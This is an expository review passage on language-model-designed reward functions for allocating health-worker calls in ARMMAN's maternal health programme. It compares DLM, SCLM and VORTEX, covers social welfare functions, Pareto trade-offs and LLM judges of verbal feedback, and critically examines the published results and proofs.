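Ties are also a problem, because the search in the proof moves on as soon as a larger weight fails to improve the rating. In the earlier example of two mothers and one call, any weight below 2 for B's group leaves the call with A. A search starting at 0.01 would find no change at 0.1 and stop raising the weight. The count of 15 therefore applies to an easier problem than the one DLM faces, and the case for reflection has to come from experiments.

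### Sixteen requests in simulation

ARMMAN supplied anonymized records of 7,668 mothers from a seven-week study in 2022. Behari and colleagues used them to estimate how likely each mother was to become or stay engaged, with and without a live call. About 20% of the mothers had received a live call. For the rest, estimates of engagement after a call must depend on other mothers' records or on assumptions, because they didn't receive one.

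Each simulation used 48 mothers drawn from this data, so each mother was about 2% of the population. Gemini Pro, Google's language model, wrote two candidate reward functions in each of two rounds. Each request therefore took four training runs, compared with 80 for Eureka. The researchers tested 16 requests, each with 200 seeds.

To compare requests, they converted the total reward $R$ of each policy, measured with their own reward function, to a normalized score:

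$$\frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{reference}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Random calls score 0, and a policy trained on the researchers' reward scores 1. If random calls earn 40 and that policy earns 60, another policy that earns 58 scores 0.9.

| Policy | Average score over 16 requests |
|---|---|
| No calls | -0.06 |
| Random calls | 0 |
| Old reward, $R(s) = s$ | 0.57 |
| DLM without reflection | 0.87 |
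| DLM with reflection | 0.93 |
| Researchers' reward | 1 |

(The paper's table of individual results gives 0.85 and 0.92 for the two DLM averages, which makes little difference.)

The old reward already scores 0.57 because keeping many mothers engaged also tends to help whichever group is named in the request. This leaves a gap of 0.43. The language model's first attempt closes about 70% of that gap and reflection brings this to about 84%, so most of the benefit comes from the first reward written for the request, before any reflection.

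Reflection produced a statistically significant improvement on 8 of the 16 requests. The largest improvement was for women who prefer evening calls and registered through an NGO, where the score rose from 0.67 to 0.90. The score fell on four requests. It dropped from 1.00 to 0.92 for the youngest and oldest mothers, and from 0.94 to 0.87 for a similar request about morning calls. The published significance tests suggest that neither of these two drops was due to chance. Robot researchers can guard against such drops by keeping the best reward so far, but DLM has no score to identify which reward is best.

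The gain from reflection may also depend on the prompt. Behari and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step. Averages calculated from their figures are 0.83 without reflection and just under 0.85 with it, so the gain almost disappeared.

### Did the model find the right features?

Precision is the proportion of the features in the model's reward that also appear in the researchers' reward, and recall is the proportion of the researchers' features that the model included. Before reflection, precision averaged about 0.61, ranging from 0.04 to 0.97 depending on the request and falling below 0.5 for half of the requests, though Behari and colleagues write that the model's rewards have "consistently high precision and recall". Reflection raised the average precision only to about 0.62.

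Recall was often much better, as the following results after reflection show:

| Group to favour | Precision | Recall | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi speakers | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Oldest mothers | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Bottom 12.5% by income | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Low education | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Women without their own phone | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.97 |

The model usually included the features the researchers had in mind but often added others, some of which may have been sensible. For the bottom 12.5% by income, for example, the researchers' reward gives a bonus to women in the 0 to 5,000 bracket but not to those in the separate bracket for no income. A model that included both brackets would score lower on precision, even though including both is reasonable.

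The result for women without their own phone is stranger, because the request is clear and the feature list names the phone's owner. One possible explanation is that the model gave a bonus when the feature "phone owner: woman" was false. Such a reward has the same effect as naming the husband's and the family's phones, but its precision and recall would both be zero.

The model has to choose the right features and also combine them correctly. When its reward included all the features needed for a multi-feature request, it matched the researchers' combination of "and" and "or" between 62% and 90% of the time, depending on the request. Confusing the two matters because a bonus for women who prefer morning calls or registered through an NGO applies to many more women than a bonus for those who meet both conditions.

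### The "Technically Challenged" request

The lowest precision, 0.04 before reflection and 0.06 after it, came from a request that Behari and colleagues label "Technically Challenged". It asked the model to infer which women might have technical trouble reaching a phone, and to give them slight preference. The researchers took this to mean women who use a phone belonging to their husband or family:

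$$0.1s + 2s \times (\text{husband's phone or family phone}).$$

In one published example, the model's first reward gave a bonus of 1.5 to women who could not read, used their husband's phone or preferred evening calls, a plausible guess at who might be hard to reach. After reflection, the bonus went to women who used their husband's phone and had registered through an NGO, ARMMAN or a primary health centre. The revision dropped the conditions on literacy and evening calls, added one unrelated to phones and still left out family phones.

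A second example shows what the model had to choose from. One candidate favoured women aged 31 to 50 who used someone else's phone. The other was

$$s \times (5 \times \text{aged 10–20} + 4 \times \text{aged 21–30} + 3 \times \text{Gujarati} + 2 \times \text{family phone} + 1).$$

The model chose this one, which is mostly about age. Behari and colleagues cite the choice as a case in which reflection departs from what they wanted. In the code it certainly looks worse. But the outcomes were almost identical:

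| Whose phone the mother used | Share of engaged weeks, first candidate | Share of engaged weeks, chosen candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | 34.7% | 33.8% |
| Her husband's | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| Her family's | 33.6% | 33.7% |

Women using someone else's phone accounted for 65.3% of the engaged weeks under the first candidate reward and 66.2% under the chosen one. The chosen reward, though odd-looking, did slightly better by the researchers' own interpretation, but a difference this small may well be noise. The model had very little evidence to go on and could not have learned from these figures that the request was about phone ownership.

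Even so, DLM averaged 0.92 on this request. Behari and colleagues suggest that the model may have found features correlated with the right ones. For instance, if women without their own phone tend to be younger, a bonus for younger women sends some calls to the right people. The starting point also helps, since the old reward scored 0.64 on this request without any information about phones. With only 48 mothers, of whom perhaps a few respond strongly to a call, quite different rewards may also select mostly the same women.

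A good score of this kind might not carry over to another population. If the programme moved to a district where older women rather than younger ones shared phones, a reward based on youth would send calls to the wrong group, while the researchers' reward would still work. A health worker could prevent this more simply by saying what she means by technical trouble.

### Tests in other languages and with more mothers

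Behari and colleagues tested DLM only in simulation, with requests only in English, and used their own reference rewards. Later studies have relaxed some of these limits. In *Multilinguality in LLM-Designed Reward Functions for Restless Bandits*, Parthasarathy, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) ran DLM with Gemini 1.0 Pro on artificial data. They translated requests into Hindi, Tamil and Tulu, which has little training text. They counted a final reward as acceptable only if it contained every relevant feature and no others.

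| Group to favour | English | Hindi | Tamil | Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young mothers | 65% | 60% | 43% | 45% |
| Middle-aged, earning under 15,000 | 3% | 3% | 8% | 0% |
| Busy in mornings and afternoons | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Free in early afternoon, likely to answer herself | 70% | 25% | 45% | 35% |
| South Indian, little education | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Older, lower income, Kannadiga | 8% | 3% | 3% | 0% |

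Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that English works significantly better. That advantage comes mainly from two requests, one of which has a standard error of 25 percentage points in English. On the other four requests, the model rarely got the features exactly right in any language, which agrees with the low precision in the original experiment.

They also looked at who received the calls, and counted a run as successful if the requested groups got more than an equal share. The success rate fell as requests became more complicated, and dropped sharply in every language once a request combined three features. Rephrasing a request noticeably changed the allocation, and more explicit wording usually helped. Complicated requests, and requests in languages with little training text, were also more likely to create inequalities along features that nobody had mentioned.

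Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, tested DLM at a more realistic size, with 2,100 simulated mothers and 210 calls a week, using the newer Gemini 2.0. DLM's policies averaged 6,073 on Behari and colleagues' reference rewards. Kim and colleagues compared DLM with Phi-3 Mini, a small open model that a charity could run without sending data to an outside company. They fine-tuned Phi-3 Mini in several ways on pairs of better and worse rewards, and its policies scored between 5,465 and 5,905. However, DLM's running time grows in proportion to the number of mothers, while the fine-tuned model writes its reward in the same time for any population.

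Kim and colleagues' training data also bear on how far to trust reflection. To label the pairs, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare the allocations that two rewards produced and choose the one that better matched the request, which is essentially what DLM's reflection does. When they deliberately corrupted some of these labels, every version of the fine-tuned model earned more on the reference rewards. They suggest that the labels were already very noisy and that the added noise kept the model from learning the errors in them.

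These experiments all used models that are now well behind the best available. A newer model would probably choose features more accurately, but it would still have to guess what a vague request means.

Other work has also been tested only in simulation. The public health test in *VORTEX* (2025) allowed 400 calls per round for 800 mothers, a far milder shortage than ARMMAN's. *PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents an application in which a health worker types a priority and sees how the new reward changes the results for each demographic group, and demonstrates it on a simulated version of a large Indian programme.

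SAHELI used the fixed reward. In their April 2026 account, Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues mention steering with a language model only as follow-up research. Behari and colleagues write that any real use would first need field tests and ethics approval, with health experts monitoring the outcome distributions and stepping in when the model misreads a request.

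## Choosing a reward when a request helps some groups at others' cost

A health worker might ask the system to prioritize both low-income women and older women. Many older women are not poor and many poor women are young, so a call often serves only one of these two preferences. When calls are scarce, any reward function written for the request also determines how many calls each group gets, which the health worker did not specify.

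In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues treat each clause of a request as a separate objective, which makes choosing a reward a multi-objective problem. One possible reward is $s \times \text{low income} + s \times \text{older}$, which gives 1 for an engaged woman in one group and 2 for one in both. Multiplying the second term by 5 would favour older women.

A candidate reward is dominated if another candidate does at least as well on both clauses and better on at least one. Nobody who cares only about those clauses has a reason to prefer a dominated reward. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front. Moving along the front helps one group at the other's expense, so people with different values can reasonably prefer different points on it.

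### When the language model makes the choice

DLM leaves the choice of reward to the language model. Verma and colleagues found that the model chose erratically when a request had two clauses. When asked to favour older women and women with little education, it picked rewards from very different parts of the Pareto front, some of which clearly favoured one group. When asked to favour older women and low-income women, and in many other cases, it picked dominated rewards. Some of these harmed one of the named groups while strongly benefiting the other.

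The other problem is that a request can hurt groups it does not mention. When DLM was asked to prioritize low-income women, their engagement rose, but engagement among highly educated women fell. Income and education are correlated, so shifting calls away from richer women also tends to shift them away from educated ones. Some of this may be unavoidable, but the health worker may not know about it or want it. Security planners could face the same problem. In a version of the paper written for that field, Verma and colleagues imagine a request for slightly more air marshals on routes to Tokyo and Paris. With a fixed number of marshals, other routes would get fewer.

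Two other studies give reasons for caution. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested 20 language models that had to distribute tasks among a community of recipients. Most of them favoured total productivity even when this produced severe inequality, and limits on answer length or social pressure in the prompt easily changed their allocations. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models' fairness judgements with people's in matched scenarios. The models tended to prefer stricter fairness constraints than people did but also behaved more selfishly, and their answers again depended on how the information was framed. The two findings seem to conflict on how strongly models favour equality, perhaps because distributing tasks and judging a division are different exercises. A health worker could not easily predict which tendency would affect her request.

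### Separating the writing from the choosing

Verma and colleagues' alternative is the Social Choice Language Model (SCLM), in which a language model writes the rewards but a fixed rule chooses among them. The rule comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine voters' conflicting preferences into one decision. SCLM treats the clauses as voters and the rewards as candidates.

1. A generator based on DLM writes four rewards in each of five rounds, and all 20 go into a pool.
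2. A scorer gives every reward a separate score for each clause.
3. A social welfare function, a rule that combines several scores into one, picks the winner. The user selects this function and can give some clauses more weight than others.

SCLM computes Whittle indices directly instead of training a neural network for each candidate. On a computer with an M1 chip and 16 GB of memory, generating 360 candidates for 18 requests took about three hours, and limits on calls to the language model caused most of the delay.

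Verma and colleagues tried two scorers. The simulator scorer first has DLM write a reward $R_i$ for clause $i$ alone. It then simulates the policy for each candidate $R$ and measures how much of the reward $R_i$ that policy earns, written $V_i(R)$. The score is the change from the default reward $R^*$:

$$\text{score}_i(R) = \frac{V_i(R) - V_i(R^*)}{V_i(R^*)}.$$

If the default policy earns 50 and the candidate's policy earns 60, the score is 0.2. In the second, quicker scorer, a language model reads the candidate's code and outcome distribution and rates the candidate from 1 to 5 on each clause.

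Both scorers still depend on a language model. In one published example, Gemini Pro was asked to focus on young mothers but wrote a reward function that favored women who had completed sixth to ninth grade. If DLM made a similar mistake in the reward for a clause, even an accurate simulation would measure the wrong thing.

### Sum, product or minimum

The choice of welfare function can decide who benefits. Suppose three candidates have the following scores on two clauses:

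| Candidate | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | **10** | 9 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |
| C | 3 | 6 | 9 | **18** | 3 |

None of the three candidates dominates another, and each wins under a different rule. A has the highest sum (the utilitarian rule), despite its very low score on the second clause. B has the highest minimum (the egalitarian rule). C has the highest product (the Nash rule), because the product penalizes a very low score but still gives credit for a high one. With positive scores, a dominated candidate cannot win on the sum or the product. It can tie on the minimum, as (4, 4) does with (4, 6), so the egalitarian rule needs a tie-break.

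All three rules are special cases of the generalized $p$-mean. For $\ell$ clauses with positive scores $s_1, \dots, s_\ell$, it is

$$f_p(s) = \left(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, which ranks candidates in the same order as the sum. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them in the same order as the product, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lowering $p$ gives the worst score more weight. In the example, A wins when $p$ is above about 0.7, C wins when $p$ is between $-1$ and about 0.7, and B wins when $p$ is below $-1$. Near either boundary, a tiny change in $p$ can alter who gets the calls.

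Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) state in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that these are the only welfare functions that satisfy several standard axioms, such as the requirement that swapping two parties' scores make no difference. The axioms do not determine $p$, and a health worker is unlikely to have an opinion on whether it should be 0.7 or $-1$.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues suggest instead giving her a small portfolio of policies to compare. For each value of $p$ up to 1, they divide the welfare of the portfolio's best policy by the highest achievable welfare, and they judge the portfolio by the lowest ratio. In the example, C alone guarantees 75%, because its minimum is 3 and B's is 4. A and B together guarantee about 91.5%, with the worst case at $p = 0.5$, where A and B both have a value of 4 and C has about 4.37.

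They also tested the idea on a version of ARMMAN's problem, choosing from a fixed set of trained policies. One well-chosen policy guaranteed about 92% of the best welfare in that set and two guaranteed 98%, whereas two policies picked at random averaged about 55%. A health worker could therefore compare two or three policies by their effects on each age or education group, without needing to know about $p$.

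### Tests with two groups

Verma and colleagues tested SCLM on 2,100 simulated mothers with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. They took the mothers' features and their behaviour without calls from ARMMAN's data, but generated the effects of calls artificially because real calls were too rare to estimate them well. Each of the 12 two-clause requests asked for high or low values of two features from age, income and education. They ran each request on 15 instances of the problem, giving 180 cases.

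The researchers judged the results by how engagement changed, compared with the default policy, among women in the highest or lowest bracket of each named feature. They did not use SCLM's own scores, because doing so would have given SCLM an unfair advantage.

| Method | Sum of the two groups' changes | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| First reward the model wrote | -0.9% | -7.3% |
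| DLM | 6.2% | -5.3% |
| DLM with advice on how to choose | 4.3% | -5.0% |
| SCLM, simulator scores, sum | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| SCLM, simulator scores, product | 20.6% | 2.1% |
| SCLM, simulator scores, minimum | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| SCLM, model's ratings, sum | 8.7% | -6.5% |
| SCLM, model's ratings, product | -0.7% | -9.9% |
| SCLM, model's ratings, minimum | 8.2% | -1.6% |

With simulator scores, SCLM clearly beat DLM under all three rules. SCLM chose from all 20 candidate rewards, whereas DLM apparently chose from the last four. The larger pool probably does not explain most of the lead, because SCLM also chose from all 20 when it used the language model's ratings, and it did much worse.

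Verma and colleagues write that SCLM with these ratings still outperformed all the baselines, but their figures do not fully support this. SCLM did worse than DLM on both measures with the product rule. With the sum rule, it did slightly worse than DLM for the group with the poorer outcome.

The minimum rule is meant to protect the group that does worse, but here it did no better for that group than the sum and gave up almost half of the combined gain. It looked better when the researchers counted the two most extreme brackets of each feature instead of one, with the worse-off group gaining 0.3% under the minimum rule and losing 1.2% under the sum. When they counted three brackets, the averages were negative for every method on both measures. The gains had gone mainly to women at the very ends of each scale, so no method would have satisfied a health worker who meant "low income" more broadly.

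### Protecting groups the request leaves out

SCLM lets the user add clauses to limit side effects. For a feature outside the request, such as education, it compares how engagement is distributed across the brackets under the new reward and under the default. It measures the difference by the earth mover's distance, which reflects how much engagement would have to move between brackets, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If neighbouring brackets are one unit apart, moving a tenth of the total engagement to the next bracket gives a distance of 0.1.

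Verma and colleagues tested these clauses on the 12 two-clause requests and six single-clause ones, using simulator scores and the sum rule:

| Method | Gain for the named groups | Average shift in other features |
|---|---|---|
| DLM | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| DLM, told to avoid shifts | -0.3% | 0.276 |
| SCLM | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| SCLM with clauses against shifts | 15.4% | 0.099 |

The extra instruction in DLM's prompt eliminated the gain and barely reduced the shifts. SCLM scored the shifts explicitly, which reduced them by more than two thirds.

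The named groups' gain also rose unexpectedly, from 13.1% to 15.4%. Adding a second goal could not improve the result on the first if the scores were exact and the pool of candidates stayed the same. The increase may be noise, as each figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The scores may also track the final measure poorly, or the added clauses may have led the model to write different candidates.

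The scales of the scores also affect the choice of reward. SCLM rescales the shift scores to range from 0 to 1 across the candidates, while a 15% improvement on a prioritization clause counts as only 0.15. The sum rule adds these scores together, so avoiding shifts gets a large weight that nobody deliberately chose.

SCLM's rewards reduced total engagement by 5.4% compared with the default. Adding a clause to protect total engagement reduced that loss to 3.9%, but also lowered the named groups' gain from 13.1% to 8.9%.

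### What the error bound covers

Since the scores contain errors, Verma and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm these errors can do. They assume that every observed score lies between $\alpha$ times and $1/\alpha$ times the true score. Choosing by the observed scores then loses at most a fraction

$$1 - \alpha^2$$

of the best welfare available in the pool. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the limit is $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$. Errors can hurt twice, because the best reward may look worse than it is and a weaker one may look better. If the best reward has a true welfare of 10 but appears to have 9, a reward with a true welfare of 8.1 can also appear to have 9 and win the tie.

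The proof requires strictly positive scores, so its bound does not cover the many zero and negative scores that SCLM's normalization produces. The simulator score is 0 if a candidate matches the default and negative if it does worse. Rescaling scores to the range 0 to 1 always gives at least one candidate a zero. For a true score of $-1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the observed score would have to be both at least $-0.9$ and at most $-1.11$, which is impossible.

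The product rule also fails when scores are negative. Two scores of -0.3 multiply to 0.09, which is higher than the 0.04 from two scores of 0.2. The paper does not explain how SCLM handles such cases.

A simple fix would be to divide by the default without subtracting it first. A 10% gain would then score 1.1 and a 10% loss 0.9, and for prioritization clauses the sum and the minimum would each select the same reward as before. The guarantee would still be weak, because it would apply to the whole score, most of which the default policy already achieves. For example, if the best reward improves both clauses by 10%, the permitted loss of 19% exceeds the entire gain.

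The bound covers the language model's ratings from 1 to 5, which are always positive. But if the model rates a candidate 4 when the correct rating is 2, $\alpha$ falls to 0.5 and the bound allows a loss of up to 75%.

### Keeping the original reward

SCLM protects total engagement only if someone adds a clause for it. *VORTEX*, by Guojun Xiong and Milind Tambe, describes a system of the same name that keeps the programme's original reward. The language model writes only a bonus or penalty for calling women with certain features:

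$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{base}}(s, a) + a\,R_h(z).$$

Here $a$ is 1 if a woman gets a call and 0 if not, $z$ describes her features, and $R_h$ is the part of the reward that the language model writes. Xiong and Tambe call this reward shaping, but the bonus is meant to change the best policy, so it is not potential-based.

They formulate the problem with two objectives. $U$ is the total original reward, and $C$ measures the mismatch between the women who get calls and the mix the health worker wants. A weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 combines them:

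$$\max_\pi \; \lambda\,U(\pi) - (1-\lambda)\,C(\pi).$$

Xiong and Tambe use this to derive the ideal form of the bonus, which is larger for groups that get fewer calls than the health worker wants and smaller for those that get more. She can rarely state $\lambda$ or the exact mix, so the language model guesses the bonuses and revises them over several rounds. After each round, the system compares the total reward and the group's share of calls with the previous round and turns the comparison into written advice for the next prompt. In one example, the total reward fell by 1.7 and coverage rose by 5.5 percentage points, and the advice was to raise the bonus for patients under 25. They call this advice a text gradient, after the gradient that gives the direction for adjusting parameters in a numerical method.

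A test of VORTEX used 800 simulated mothers, 100 in each of eight groups defined by high or low income, education and age. The planner could call up to 400 of them per round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reward bonuses. Under the original reward, low-income women got 22% of the calls. When the request favoured them, their share rose to 75% and total reward fell somewhat.

Low-income women, who made up half of the population, ended up with three times as many calls as high-income women. That is a large change for a preference that Xiong and Tambe describe as slight.

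In the simulation, such a shift also loses fairly little engagement overall. Among disengaged women of the same age and education, a call raises the chance of engaging by the same amount at both income levels, for example from 10% to 65% with high income and from 20% to 75% with low income. The original reward probably favours high-income women because they are more likely to stay engaged if the calls continue.

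Xiong and Tambe compared VORTEX with DLM over five rounds. VORTEX's total reward settled after an initial drop, and the favoured group's share of calls rose steadily. DLM's results swung widely, and its highest coverage of low-income women coincided with a collapse in total reward. Some of VORTEX's stability must come from its design, since it always keeps the original reward and its prompt suggests bonuses no larger than about 0.02. The original reward is 0.6 higher for an engaged woman than for a disengaged one, so bonuses of this size can do only limited damage.

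Xiong and Tambe did not test VORTEX against SCLM. Their comparison table lists SCLM as unable to handle multiple objectives, although Verma and colleagues built it to do so. Chen and colleagues call for systematic study of multi-objective trade-offs in language-model rewards, and comparing the two systems directly would be a good place to start.

VORTEX's prompt also contains much of the interpretation that the language model would otherwise have to do. It names the group to favour, sets a target of 50% of the calls, and specifies a positive bonus for that group and zero or negative bonuses for the others. With a numerical target and essentially one bonus to adjust, a simple numerical search might do as well as a language model, but the experiments do not include one.

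### Does the verbal feedback converge?

Xiong and Tambe prove that VORTEX converges to a Pareto-optimal compromise between $U$ and $C$. The theorem supposes that the language model's understanding of the preference corresponds to some value of $\lambda$. It also makes three assumptions:

- The planner always finds the best possible policy for the current reward.
- The mismatch $C$ is a convex function of who gets the calls.
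- The verbal feedback acts as an estimate of the gradient, with limited noise and little or no bias.

The first assumption is demanding, because practical planners for restless bandits use heuristics. The proof also requires the results to change smoothly with the bonus, but in the earlier example of two mothers, the call moved all at once when the weight passed 2. The final step assumes that the whole two-objective problem is convex, which is not one of the listed assumptions.

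The proof's formula for the gradient is also wrong. A perfect planner already earns as much of the original reward as possible with no bonus, so a small bonus cannot increase it, but the formula implies an increase for every group that receives calls.

The theorem depends most on its assumption about feedback, which is that a language model's revisions behave like suitably shrinking steps along an accurate gradient. A numerical method that takes such steps converges under fairly broad conditions, so the difficult question is whether the model's revisions behave this way.

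The published log, from a run that favoured older women, gives little support for this. In the first round, the model set a bonus of 0.02 for older women and a penalty of 0.01 for younger ones, and the older women's share of calls rose from 47.6% to 53.3%. The feedback reported that the 50% target had been achieved, but also recommended a larger bonus to reach it. In the second round, the model returned the same numbers. The share rose to 54.0% and the total reward fell by 14.2, presumably by chance. The system reported these differences as it would report the effect of a revision.

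Even if the theorem held for a real language model, it would guarantee only that the system reaches some point on the Pareto front. Which point it reached would depend on the wording of the request and how the model interpreted it. In Xiong and Tambe's illustration, two runs from the same starting point reached different compromises, one with more total reward and the other with a closer match to the preference. They see this as a way to explore the options, because someone who dislikes a result can give more feedback and run the system again. With SCLM, by contrast, the user can inspect the rule and the scores behind a choice.

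### When weights can reach every compromise

VORTEX's theory also relies on the claim that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives, but candidate B, with scores of 4 and 4, is a counterexample. If the first clause has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1 - w$, the weighted sums are $1 + 8w$ for A, 4 for B and $6 - 3w$ for C. B matches or beats A only when $w$ is at most 3/8, and C only when $w$ is at least 2/3. No weight meets both conditions, so B never has the highest sum, even though neither A nor C dominates it.

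Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that if policies can choose actions at random, the set of achievable results is convex, and weighted sums with positive weights reach every Pareto-optimal policy. If each policy must always choose the same action in a given state, weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal policies. They can also miss some when a system chooses from a fixed list, such as SCLM's pool of 20 rewards.

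Randomization makes the claim true by removing points like B from the front. A lottery held at the start that picks A with probability 1/6 and C with probability 5/6 gives average scores of 4 and about 5.2, which dominates B. Weights still give little control over which lottery to use, because A, C and every lottery between them tie at $w = 5/11$, and at any other weight either A or C is the single best choice.

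A lottery may not appeal to a health worker who will run the programme only once. Kim, Moondra and colleagues distinguish between the welfare of the average result, which suits a policy that runs many times, and the average of each run's welfare, which suits a single use. The lower of the lottery's average scores is 4, the same as B's. But in any one run the lottery's lower score is either 1 or 3, averaging about 2.7, whereas B's is always 4.

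Qiu and colleagues recommend a different formula, Tchebycheff scalarization, which can reach every Pareto-optimal policy even without randomization. It measures how far a candidate falls short of the best available score on each clause, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and selects the candidate whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The best scores in the example are 9 and 6. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the largest weighted shortfall is 3 for A, 2 for B and 2.4 for C, so the formula selects B. They leave open how to train non-randomized policies efficiently with this formula, but applying it to a list of 20 scored rewards would take a few lines of code.

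## Turning vague verbal feedback into a learning signal

People who have seen the results of a reward function usually comment in words instead of proposing a numerical weight. A health worker might ask for "a bit more" for older women, or just say that the new call list feels wrong. VORTEX's written feedback contained numbers because it came from a program that had measured the results. A person's comment often leaves out something the learner needs, and the right method depends on what is missing.

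| What is missing | Example | Method | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number for a degree | "A bit more for older women" | Collect a few results that the person accepts or rejects | The examples fall on both sides of the limit she has in mind |
| The criterion | "Negotiate in a versatile way" | Let a language model fill the gap from examples or general knowledge | The model's usual meaning is also the speaker's |
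| The reason for a mood | "That wasn't helpful" | Convert the tone into a number, or keep every explanation that fits the remark | The learner's action caused the mood |
| A scale for a comparison | "The second plan was better" | Learn from many pairwise choices | The person's preferences are stable and point to one winner |

### A language model as the judge

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced using a language model's verdict directly as the reward. Before training, the user writes a single prompt that describes the desired behaviour or gives a few examples. A small program then turns what the learner did into text, and GPT-3 answers whether it fits what the user wants. "Yes" becomes a reward of 1 and "No" a reward of 0. A person can read the code that Eureka's model writes, but not the rule behind GPT-3's verdicts, which stays inside the model.

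They tried this on three tasks. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A user may want an agent to reject unfair offers but be unable to name the exact cut-off. The prompt therefore contained either ten labelled offers or one offer with a short explanation. It left out the cut-off, which was 30% of the money in one version and 60% in another.

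The second task used four classic two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt named an objective, such as equality or the greatest total welfare, but gave no examples. In the third task, an agent bargained over books, hats and balls in a style such as "stubborn" or "versatile". The prompt conveyed the style through three examples with explanations. Kwon and colleagues measured success using definitions that they did not give GPT-3. They defined a versatile negotiator, for instance, as one that never makes the same proposal twice.

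| Task | Correct verdicts, baseline | Correct verdicts, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, baseline | Agent accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Two-player games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

The baseline was GPT-3 without a stated objective for the two-player games, and a small classifier trained on the same examples for the other tasks. In the ultimatum game, the classifier did about as well as GPT-3 when both had ten examples. With a single example, GPT-3 outperformed the classifier because it could use the explanation. Without the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy fell by about 32% on average. In the negotiation task, the classifier needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3.

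In the two-player games, verdicts that were only 61% accurate still produced agents that were 88% accurate. Several outcomes can satisfy an objective, and an agent has to find only one, whereas a verdict scored zero if it included any wrong outcome. GPT-3 may have memorized these famous games, since its accuracy fell when Kwon and colleagues shuffled which payoffs went with which actions.

They also asked ten people to choose or invent a negotiating style and label three sample negotiations. These users then rated how well two agents matched their style on a scale from 1 to 5. The agent trained on their labels averaged 3.7, and an agent trained on the same labels reversed averaged 1.6. An agent trained to do the opposite is easy to beat, so a comparison with an agent trained for no particular style would have been a stricter test of whether the system had captured each person's style.

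GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. For the "stubborn" style, the explanations in the prompt mattered more than the exact word. Replacing "stubborn" with synonyms such as "obstinate" lowered the accuracy of the verdicts from 97% to 91%, while changing or removing the explanations lowered it to 79%. A yes-or-no reward also ignores degree, so a slightly stubborn agent and an extremely stubborn one can both earn 1.

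### From mood to a number

Bouneffouf and Feraud propose using sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative a text is, to turn remarks such as "That wasn't helpful" into rewards. They do not test the proposal.

A language model may fail to learn from verbal feedback even when the words state the outcome plainly. In *TextBandit*, Lim, Damerla and colleagues (2025) had four small models choose between slot machines and, after each choice, told them only whether they had earned a token. They report that three of the models chose the best machine 25% to 38% of the time, compared with 51.1% for Thompson sampling and 89.2% for the fourth model, Qwen3-4B.

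These figures are hard to trust. The paper reports that Qwen3-4B earned 11,150 tokens from 12,500 choices, but always choosing the best machine, which paid out 65% of the time, would yield only about 8,125. Since 11,150 is exactly 89.2% of 12,500, the "reward" probably counts choices of the best machine. The random baseline's rate of 31.8% matches an average over games with two to five machines, and the models' rates may not cover the same mix of games.

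When a language model misreads comments at random, a bandit needs more of them to learn which reply is better. Suppose reply A solves 70% of customers' problems and reply B solves 50%. If the model misreads one comment in five at random, A appears to succeed 62% of the time and B still 50%. A still looks better, but the bandit needs roughly three times as many comments to be as sure of it as it would be without the errors. Random misreading shows up when the same comment gets different scores on different occasions, and averaging reduces it.

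Errors that follow tone are worse. Suppose B is warmly worded and customers answer warmly even when it fails. The following scores, on a scale from -1 to 1, are invented to show the effect:

| | Problems solved | Score when solved | Score when not solved | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A, curt | 70% | 0.4 | -0.6 | 0.10 |
| Reply B, warm | 50% | 0.8 | -0.1 | 0.35 |

A bandit trained on these scores would settle on B, and more comments would only make it more confident. Repeating the scoring would not reveal the problem, because every repetition could give the same score. A better check is to rewrite a comment in a politer or blunter tone without changing its content, which should leave the score about the same.

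### Learning without seeing the reward

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) treats verbal feedback as evidence about a hidden reward instead of giving each remark a score. In every round, the learner takes an action $a$ and reads feedback $o$. The learner never sees the action's reward, which is between 0 and 1 and counts towards regret.

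The learner considers a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis $\eta$ is a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward for every action and the feedback it would produce. In film recommendation, a hypothesis might be a detailed description of what a user enjoys. The set has to include the true hypothesis, and the theory makes three further assumptions:

- Given a hypothesis, the learner can work out the reward of any action.
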